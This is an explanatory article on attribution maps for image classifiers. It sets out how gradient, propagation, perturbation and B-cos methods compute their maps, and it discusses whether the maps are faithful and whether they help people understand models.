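# Input attribution maps for image classifiers: what they show and whether they help people understand the model

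## Image classifiers, attribution maps and what counts as help

An input attribution map marks the parts of an image that count for or against one output of an image classifier. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "lighthouse" or "Siberian husky". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers learned in training rather than set by hand, so inspecting the program does not reveal why it classified a particular photograph as a lighthouse. Attribution maps are the most common attempt to explain such classifications. They are usually coloured overlays on the photograph, and many researchers call them saliency maps.

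People disagree about how valuable attribution maps are, partly because they want several things from them. They want a map to reflect the model accurately, to be easy to read, and to make the reader better at some task. A map can meet one of these goals without meeting the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the rest.

### From pixels to a map

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer puts out one raw score for each class. This raw score is the logit. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used for some of the earliest maps of this kind had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs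 and put out 1,000 logits. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{s_A}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}$$

Here $s_A$ is the logit of class A, and the sum runs over all classes. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

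Suppose that brightening one pixel very slightly raises the lighthouse logit. The derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel is the rise divided by the change in brightness (strictly, the limit of that ratio as the change shrinks to zero). The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input number. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of the derivative at every pixel as a picture, which is gradient saliency in its simplest form. Large values mark the pixels where a tiny change moves the score the most. The researchers added that one could expect those pixels to lie on the object, but this was a guess about the network, and the computation doesn't guarantee it.

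*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) illustrates what users see with several versions of a lighthouse photograph. One shows the areas that people find most relevant, as estimated from their eye movements. Another has a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a very popular method. In a typical heatmap, warm colours mark the regions with high values and cool colours cover the rest. Three more versions show only the top 5% of the image according to Grad-CAM and two other methods. Each version is based on a number for each pixel or region. In principle, this number is positive if the region raised the logit and negative if it lowered it. Many maps leave out part of this information, since gradient saliency keeps only the size of the derivative and Grad-CAM discards negative values.

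### Post-hoc and model-inherent explanations

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM are post-hoc methods, which researchers apply to a finished network that wasn't designed to be explained. A model-inherent explanation comes from the computation of a model that was designed to allow one. For example, *COMIX* (2025) describes how all the layers of a B-cos network collapse into a single linear transform for any given picture. The map comes from that transform.

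*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so every explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere. Rudin's main target is a second model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the second is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. An attribution map makes no predictions of its own, so these percentages do not apply to it directly, but the same worry does, because a map reduces a huge computation to one picture without showing what was left out.

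A method should not be trusted just because it is called inherently interpretable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that claims of inherent interpretability should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Its cautionary example is attention, a mechanism in language models that many researchers regarded as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on that view.

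### True, readable, useful

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person would consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers often treat the two as the same, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people believe it.

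A standard example is a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained a network with this fault for their experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Suppose one map of a picture highlights the animal's face and another highlights the snow. Most people would prefer the first map and misjudge the model, because the second map exposes the fault even though it looks like a mistake.

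*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that an attractive map can be false. The paper describes a network built so that the bottom 54 rows of the picture, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network's top five answers included the right one 87.0% of the time, against 90.4% for the same network without the block. The test pictures had one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom rows. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower animal too. On average, the bottom rows held 22.7% of the map's strength (the norm of that part divided by the norm of the whole) when the true figure was zero, so Grad-CAM fails the "no other region" half of the definition. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each of the network's internal feature maps a single weight for the whole picture, even where later layers ignore part of it. A variant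 named HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the bottom rows, but it also left the strip above them blank, for a total of 61% of the picture. Pixels in that strip could affect the score, so HiResCAM risks failing the "every region" half.

A map that follows an object's outline can look convincing even if it reveals little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce maps that hardly depend on the model, and compared them to edge detectors, which trace outlines without any training. Sharp maps can also mislead. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), one method highlighted compact patches on the fingers, while plain Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the area around it. When the researchers restricted the input to the compact patches, the network's confidence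 fell by 97.4% on average, and they judged the sharper maps less faithful. Some of that fall may be due to how little of the image a small patch leaves visible, so this result alone doesn't establish which maps are more faithful.

The opposite mistake is to blame the map for a fault in the model. If a map for a mammogram misses the tumour, the map may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the classifier ignores tumours. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) separates these possibilities with two measurements. The first tests the map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and checking whether the classifier's score drops more than when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. The second tests the classifier without using the map. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in score with the effect of filling in same-shaped patches elsewhere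 in the breast.

Readability is broader than plausibility, since an implausible map, such as the snow map, can still be easy to read. Colin and colleagues give a complete list of the classifier's parameters as an extreme example of a faithful explanation that no person could read or use, even though it contains everything needed to predict the model's behavior.

Whether a map is useful depends on the task. Müller distinguishes tasks that focus on the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding its biases, from tasks that focus on the image, such as identifying the bird in a picture with the AI's help. A common measure for AI-focused tasks is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a version called forward simulation, in which a participant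 receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Success at such a task does not necessarily show that the explanation is true. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) counts forward simulation as possible evidence of faithfulness, with caveats. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways researchers test faithfulness, but they reject the general inference from good user performance to a faithful explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though none of the maps reflected the model's computation. Colin and colleagues saw a similar problem with simulatability itself, since a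 map that only encoded the answer would let people "predict" the model perfectly. They therefore showed maps during training but not during the test.

### Where, but not what

If the lighthouse map is faithful and the red patch covers the tower, the viewer learns that the tower raised the logit, but not why. The cause might be the taper of the walls, the painted stripes, the lamp room, or any bright vertical bar against a sky, and the map would look the same in each case. Colin and colleagues point out that knowing an animal's ears matter does not reveal whether the network responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. Rudin gives a more extreme example, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph look essentially the same. Model-inherent maps have this limit too. *FaCT* (2025), which builds on B-cos networks, notes that B-cos maps highlight important pixels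 without explaining which concepts the model uses.

A map also doesn't show how regions work together. Suppose a classifier gives "lighthouse" a score of 10 if it detects either a tower or a lamp room, and 0 if it detects neither. Removing either one alone from an image that has both doesn't change the score, so each seems to deserve a zero, but removing both lowers the score by 10. A viewer who adds up the regions' numbers to predict the effect of a removal will be wrong in at least one of these three cases, whatever the numbers are. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind heatmaps that fails in this example, that different parts of the input contribute independently. When that assumption is badly wrong, even a careful reader of a well-made map will draw some false conclusions.

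### Why this class, and why not that one

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to AI, describes why-questions as contrasts between a fact and a foil, something that did not happen. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why Elmo drank water rather than tea.

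*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; in the 2026 AAAI proceedings) turns this into a taxonomy of maps with two axes. The reference-frame axis separates pointwise maps, for questions like "Why husky?", from contrastive maps, for questions like "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" The granularity axis separates questions about a single class from questions about a group of classes ("Why dog?"). The answers can differ a great deal. For example, fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

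For a pointwise map, the method explains the logit of one class. For a contrastive map, Elisha and colleagues apply the same method to the difference between two scores, and for a group they add up its members' scores. The table gives an invented example in which three regions account for all of each logit.

| Region | Husky logit | Shih-tzu logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 5 | 0 |
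| Coat | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The pointwise husky map is brightest on the head, which didn't help the model choose between the breeds. The contrastive map shows only the coat. If these were the only two classes, a gap of 3 would give the husky a probability of about 95%, no matter how much the head and the grass added to both scores.

Someone making an attribution map can choose between the logit and the probability without noticing. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. That is a reason to start from the probability when the question is contrastive. The probability's gradient is proportional to the gradient of the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) therefore describes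 maps that start from the softmax output as weighted contrastive explanations.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The method gave the same map for both classes, showing both animals. Contrastive versions of the method separated the animals, but according to the paper, these maps don't make sense to a viewer for some classes.

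Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods by removing pixels and tracking how the scores changed. They had no human participants, so their claim about what users want to know rests on earlier research. Their distinction still matters in practice, because a map can be entirely faithful to the husky logit and mislead someone who wanted to know why the model didn't answer shih-tzu.

### Kinds of evidence

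A mathematical proof can show that a method has a property on every input its assumptions cover, but not that the property matters to anyone. Tests with known answers, like the network with the dead zone, can prove a map wrong, but passing them does not guarantee that the method's next map on an ordinary network will be right. Ratings measure how clear or convincing people find a map, and people can find a wrong map convincing. Experiments with objective tasks measure directly whether maps help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard tests with real users doing the real task as strong evidence, though only for that task. Automated scores cannot replace these experiments, since Müller reports that they typically diverge from how people perform. Meta-analysis can estimate the average effect across many experiments and how much it varies, but only within the range of tasks and participants that researchers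 chose.

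## How gradient, propagation and perturbation methods compute a map

Most post-hoc methods belong to one of three families. Gradient methods take derivatives of the logit, propagation methods send the score backwards through the layers under special rules, and perturbation methods alter the picture and record how the output changes. A network with only two pixels is enough to show how most of them work and why they disagree. Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of the two pixels, and let the network's single logit be

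$$f(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-2)$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Classic image networks apply it between layers. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are pixel values, 2 and 1 are weights and −2 is a bias, a constant that the network adds for every image. At $a=2$ and $b=1$, the sum is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, so the output is 3. An attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributed to that output.

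### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

When $a$ increases very slightly, the output rises by twice that increase, and when $b$ increases very slightly, the output rises by as much as $b$ did, so the gradient is (2, 1). In a real network, backpropagation computes the derivatives for all pixels in a single backward pass, so this map takes the least computation of any. Simonyan and colleagues justified it as a first-order Taylor approximation, in which the logit behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels close to a given picture, with the derivatives as the weights. Each pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour value, and they displayed the largest in absolute value.

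The gradient measures sensitivity, and a pixel's sensitivity can differ greatly from its contribution. If $a$ were 10, the first pixel would put 20 into the sum instead of 4, but the gradient would still be (2, 1). Input times gradient takes the pixel's value into account:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution to pixel $i$. In the example, the method gives attributions of (4, 1), which add up to 5, although the output is 3. The difference is the bias of −2, which the method assigns to neither pixel.

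Multiplying by the input also makes the map depend on which colour is encoded as zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Many networks instead receive images with the average training image subtracted, so the pixels that match the average drop out of the map.

### A ReLU network as W(x)x + b(x)

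In the two-pixel network, the shortfall of input times gradient is exactly the bias. The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. Take a network with one hidden layer, which first computes $W_1x+b_1$. The ReLU then keeps the positive entries and sets the rest to zero. That is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D(x)$ with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The output is therefore

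$$f(x)=w_2^{\top}D(x)\,(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=\underbrace{w_2^{\top}D(x)W_1}_{W(x)}\,x+\underbrace{w_2^{\top}D(x)b_1+b_2}_{b(x)}$$

Each further layer adds another factor to $W(x)$ and another term to $b(x)$. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes the expansion out for three hidden layers. A small enough change to the picture switches no unit on or off, so $D(x)$ stays as it is and $W(x)$ is simply the gradient. (The exceptions are pictures that put some unit exactly at its threshold, where the gradient is undefined.)

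This equation is exact, unlike the Taylor approximation, which becomes less accurate as the picture changes. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) includes a numerical check in which the two sides differed by less than one part in a trillion, which is rounding error. The equation needs a fixed pattern of units, so it fails if dropout, which disables units at random during training, is still running.

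Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that in a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel doubles the output, $b(x)$ is zero, and input times gradient sums exactly to the logit. Ordinary networks do have biases, which can supply much of the output when the gradient is close to zero, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Srinivas and Fleuret also treat the constants in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using averages from training, as biases. They found that these constants were often much larger than the explicit biases.

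FullGrad adds maps of the bias terms to the map of input times gradient. The underlying terms add up to the logit, but the values in the displayed map do not, because FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding them.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of deep networks are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. To look for the cause, Smilkov and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked one pixel's derivatives as the photograph gradually changed into its noisy copy. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the picture.

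These swings occur because $W(x)$ jumps when a unit turns on or off, even though the output changes continuously. A deep network has many units, and training optimizes for correct answers without keeping the slopes steady between nearly identical pictures.

SmoothGrad averages the speckle away. It adds random noise to the picture $n$ times, computes a gradient map $M$ for each copy and takes the mean:

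$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by eye. They recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This no longer holds if the user takes absolute values before averaging. In the two-pixel example, faint noise leaves the gradient of (2, 1) almost unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 turns the ReLU off about 9% of the time and reduces the average gradient to roughly (1.82, 0.91).

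The averaging may also remove scattered pixels that are central to the network's decision, as Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which still uses SmoothGrad, treats the question as open.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline problem

A gradient can also be zero for a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ alone raised the output. This is called saturation, and it happens when the input already contains enough evidence that slightly more or less doesn't change the output.

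Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real picture, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each pixel travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

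In the example, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through the points $(2\alpha,\alpha)$. The ReLU is off for the first 40% of the path, until $5\alpha$ exceeds 2, and the gradient there is zero. The gradient is (2, 1) for the remaining 60%, so the average gradient is (1.2, 0.6). Multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives (2.4, 0.6).

These numbers add up to 3, the difference between the output at the picture and the output at the baseline. The total always equals this difference, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. This property, that the attributions add up to the output or to its difference from a baseline output, is called completeness. It can also be used to check the computation, which replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. With only two steps, halfway and at the end, both gradients in the example would be (2,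 1) and the total would be 5 instead of 3, so the steps are too coarse.

Completeness fixes the total but leaves open how to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose score is near zero and which carries no signal. The first condition does not settle the matter even for two pixels. The network outputs 0 at each of these baselines:

| Baseline | Attribution to $a$ | Attribution to $b$ |
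|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, $b$ gets zero attribution because it already has its baseline value. With a black baseline, the same happens to every black pixel in a photograph, including those of a black ball. Researchers have also used a blurred copy of the picture or the average image as the baseline, or averaged the results over many training images used as baselines. Each choice gives a different complete map. The straight path from the baseline to the picture can also pass through pictures unlike anything in the training data, where the network's slopes may mean little. The baseline determines what the picture is compared with, so a map can't be fully interpreted unless its baseline is stated.

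### Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation

Backpropagation passes a signal down from the logit and, at each ReLU, blocks it if the unit was off. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, also blocks the signal wherever it is negative:

$$R_{\text{below}}=\mathbf 1[z>0]\;\mathbf 1[R_{\text{above}}>0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

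Here $z$ is the input to the ReLU, $R$ is the signal, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pixel can then have a positive value only if some path leads from it to the logit through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains its maps this way.

Guided backpropagation produces a sharp map with one backward pass, but the map is no longer the gradient of any function. The method discards evidence that works by suppressing other units. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show in *Grad-CAM* that it produces nearly the same map for the cat and the dog in one photograph. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from guided backpropagation, among other methods, depend little on the model.

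Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit as the total "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the next layer, down to the pixels. Under its simplest rule, a unit $i$ receives a share in proportion to what it fed into each unit $j$ above it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

In the example, the pixels contribute 4 and 1 to the sum, so they receive 2.4 and 0.6 of the 3. This matches Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, though the two methods generally give different results in deeper networks. If the rule treats the bias as another input, the pixels receive 4 and 1 and the bias receives −2. Real applications use different rules for different layers, some of which favour positive contributions, and the name "LRP" does not specify which rules were used. LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

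Because LRP divides relevance layer by layer, its map depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that produce the same output for every input but get different LRP maps. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as immune to this problem. Given the counterexample, their claim can hold only under restrictions, such as to ReLU networks without biases. For those networks, they note, one common rule reduces to input times gradient.

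### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the inside of a convolutional network, a network that slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where the filter responded. The method computes the derivative of the class's logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. Averaging over the $Z$ cells of a map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

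It then adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative cells to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The map shows where the network detected patterns that, on average, favour the class. If the feature maps go straight into an average and a final weighted sum, the cells of $L^c$, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to the logit minus its bias. This does not hold in other networks.

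Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to object parts but positions are still available. Maps from earlier layers distinguish less well between classes. In the networks they describe, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. For a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth contours of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from enlarging the grid to the size of the picture. The method requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

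### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the researchers slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering the face of a Pomeranian made that probability fall sharply, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", because there was a ball in the picture too. For a patch $p$, occlusion computes

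$$\phi_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }p\text{ replaced})$$

In the example, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it from 3 to 2, so the result is (3, 1). Each position of the square requires a forward pass, so a 14 by 14 grid of positions requires 196 passes. The user must choose the square's size and colour. With a small square, the map may miss a large object that the network can recognise from any part of it, and a grey square is itself a shape that the network may respond to.

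LIME, whose name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many parts at once. It divides the picture into segments of similar colour, known as superpixels, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of the visible segments, to the outputs:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z\pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

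Here $z$ lists which segments are visible, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The weights in $g$ are the attributions. The two-pixel network has four possible copies, with outputs of 3 (both pixels visible), 2 (only $a$), 0 (only $b$) and 0 (neither). If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the attributions are (2.5, 0.5). If each hidden pixel halves a copy's weight, they are about (2.67, 0.67). The attributions therefore depend on the weighting, the choice of segments and the colour used to cover hidden segments.

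Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. The players here are segments or pixels, and each player's share is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the players could appear:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ players, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the players in $S$ are visible. In the example, if $a$ appears first, it adds 2 and $b$ then adds 1. If $b$ appears first, it adds nothing and $a$ then adds 3. The average is 2.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. These averages add up to the output, 3, because the amounts added in each order also total 3.

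Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every subset of segments, or about a thousand trillion forward passes for 50 segments. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Single pixels require even more computation, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in just one of the possible orders takes 10,000 runs of the network.

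The Shapley formula also doesn't define "not visible". One can paint over the missing segments with a fixed colour or fill them with content that plausibly fits the rest. Sarpong and Commey stress that these two options give the same result in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not.

### Why correct calculations disagree

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Total | What the numbers measure |
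|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | – | Change in output per small change in the pixel |
| Input times gradient | 4 | 1 | 5 | Each pixel's part of $W(x)x$ |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 | Share of the rise on the way from (0, 0) |
| Setting one pixel to zero | 3 | 1 | 4 | Loss when the other pixel stays |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | Average gain over both orders |

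The gradient has no meaningful total, since its entries are rates. (They happen to add up to 3 here, but they would still do so at $a=10$, where the output is 19.)

The other four rows differ in how they treat the bias. The pixels add 4 and 1 to the sum, and the bias subtracts 2. Input times gradient doesn't subtract any of that 2 from the pixels' contributions. Integrated Gradients subtracts 1.6 from $a$ and 0.4 from $b$, in proportion to what they add, while Shapley values subtract 1.5 and 0.5. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3 rather than 4 because the ReLU stops the output from falling below zero. All the calculations are correct, but nothing in the network determines how to divide the bias between the pixels, so each method uses its own convention.

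It isn't always obvious which complete method is best. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller input. Shapley values assign half to each input, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients, call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

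Methods also disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline and remove features in the same way.

### Vision transformers and the methods still in use

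Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, when nearly all image classifiers were convolutional ReLU networks. Many classifiers are now vision transformers, which split the image into square patches and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention. Attention is not piecewise linear, so the products of a transformer's gradient and its input do not add up to the class score, even without biases.

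Attention rollout builds a map directly from a transformer's attention weights, multiplying them across the layers to estimate how much each patch influenced the result. Attention weights leave out information that flows through other parts of the network, so later methods adapted LRP's rules to transformers or took gradients with respect to the attention weights. Perturbation methods still work, but they usually hide whole patches. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting maps are coarse and blocky.

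Several older methods are still standard baselines. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compares its new method with Grad-CAM, four methods related to it, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. On a transformer, it applies Grad-CAM to the output of a late layer instead of to convolutional feature maps. The plain gradient is now used mainly as a component of other methods.

### Learned rankings, region search and shapes

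Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to draw the maps. It learns to rank pixels so that the classifier's probability falls quickly when the top-ranked pixels are removed from the image and rises quickly when they are added to a blank one. Sorting has no useful derivative, so they replace it with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can be partly in one rank and partly in another. The network is trained once per classifier and then produces a detailed map in a single forward pass, even for a vision transformer.

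The targets depend only on the order of the pixels, so the values in the map are not contributions and need not sum to any particular total. The targets are also the deletion and insertion scores that researchers commonly use to grade attribution maps, so high scores are weaker evidence for this method than for one that didn't train on them.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, treat attribution as a search for the best order in which to reveal regions. For a set of regions $X$ out of all regions $U$, the score to maximise is

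$$F(X)=G(X)+G(U)-G(U\setminus X)$$

where $G$ is the model's response to the visible regions. The first term rewards regions that are enough to produce the response, and the other two reward regions whose removal destroys it. In the two-pixel network, $a$ scores 2 + 3 − 0 = 5 and $b$ scores 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, so $a$ comes first.

The usual greedy search adds the best region, scores all the remaining ones again and repeats. With 100 regions, it scores 5,050 candidate sets. PhaseWin scans all the regions only at the start of each phase, sets aside those that add little and compares the most promising few in detail. With fixed settings, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. Gu and colleagues report rankings almost as good as those of the full greedy search.

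MorphoSHAP keeps the Shapley formula but uses shapes in the image as the players. It divides the image into connected light and dark shapes, with small shapes nested inside larger ones, and labels each by size and geometry, such as "circle" or "elongated". KernelSHAP then estimates each shape's contribution, replacing hidden shapes with mid-grey. The output can be a heatmap or a sentence stating, for example, that a large elongated structure supported the class and a small rectangle counted against it. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that the choice of unit is a central decision, because changing the players changes the game and therefore the Shapley values.

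Labels like these only partly show what the network responded to at a given location. They are assigned from the shape's outline, without using the classifier, so a shape labelled "elongated" may have affected the classifier's output because of its colour instead.

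## How B-cos networks produce their maps, and how these differ from gradients

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) proposed changing the network itself instead of finding a better way to summarise a trained one. The aim was for the matrix $W(x)$, which every ReLU network already has, to account for the whole output and show patterns that a person can recognise. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to normalisation layers and vision transformers.

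The design relies on dynamic linearity, which means that the output equals a matrix times the input, $f(x)=W(x)x$, where the matrix depends only on the input and the network's parameters. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), which extends the design to graph networks, defines the property this way.

Any function with a single output fits this definition if we use the weights $f(x)\,x/\lVert x\rVert^2$, as long as the input isn't all zeros. The resulting map would add up exactly to the output but show only which input numbers are large. So it matters where the matrix comes from. In a B-cos network, it is the product of the weights that the layers applied to this particular picture.

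The earlier CoDA-Net (convolutional dynamic alignment network) had the same aim. Its units compute a new weight vector for every input. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) describes how raising a unit's average output over a set of inputs turns its weight vectors towards those inputs, and how a stack of such layers keeps both this behaviour and the dynamic linearity. In *Optimising for Interpretability*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) scaled CoDA-Nets up to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by combining them with conventional networks. The combined networks explain the output through contributions from intermediate layers rather than from pixels. B-cos units are simpler and can be used in every layer of existing architectures.

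### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The sum equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input vector, times the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$w^{\top}x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,\cos(x,w)$$

The cosine of the angle between the input and weight vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An ordinary unit can produce a large output because the input resembles the weights, or merely because the weights are large.

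A B-cos unit rules out the second case. It scales the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the weighted sum by a power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w^{\top}x$$

The designer chooses the number $B$, usually 2. At $B=1$ the extra factor is 1, and only the unit-length weights distinguish the unit from an ordinary one without a bias. Because $\hat w^{\top}x=\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,\hat w)$, the size of the output is $\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}$. A cosine never exceeds 1, so

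$$|\text{B-cos}(x;w)|\le\lVert x\rVert$$

The unit reaches this upper bound only if the input lies exactly along the weight vector.

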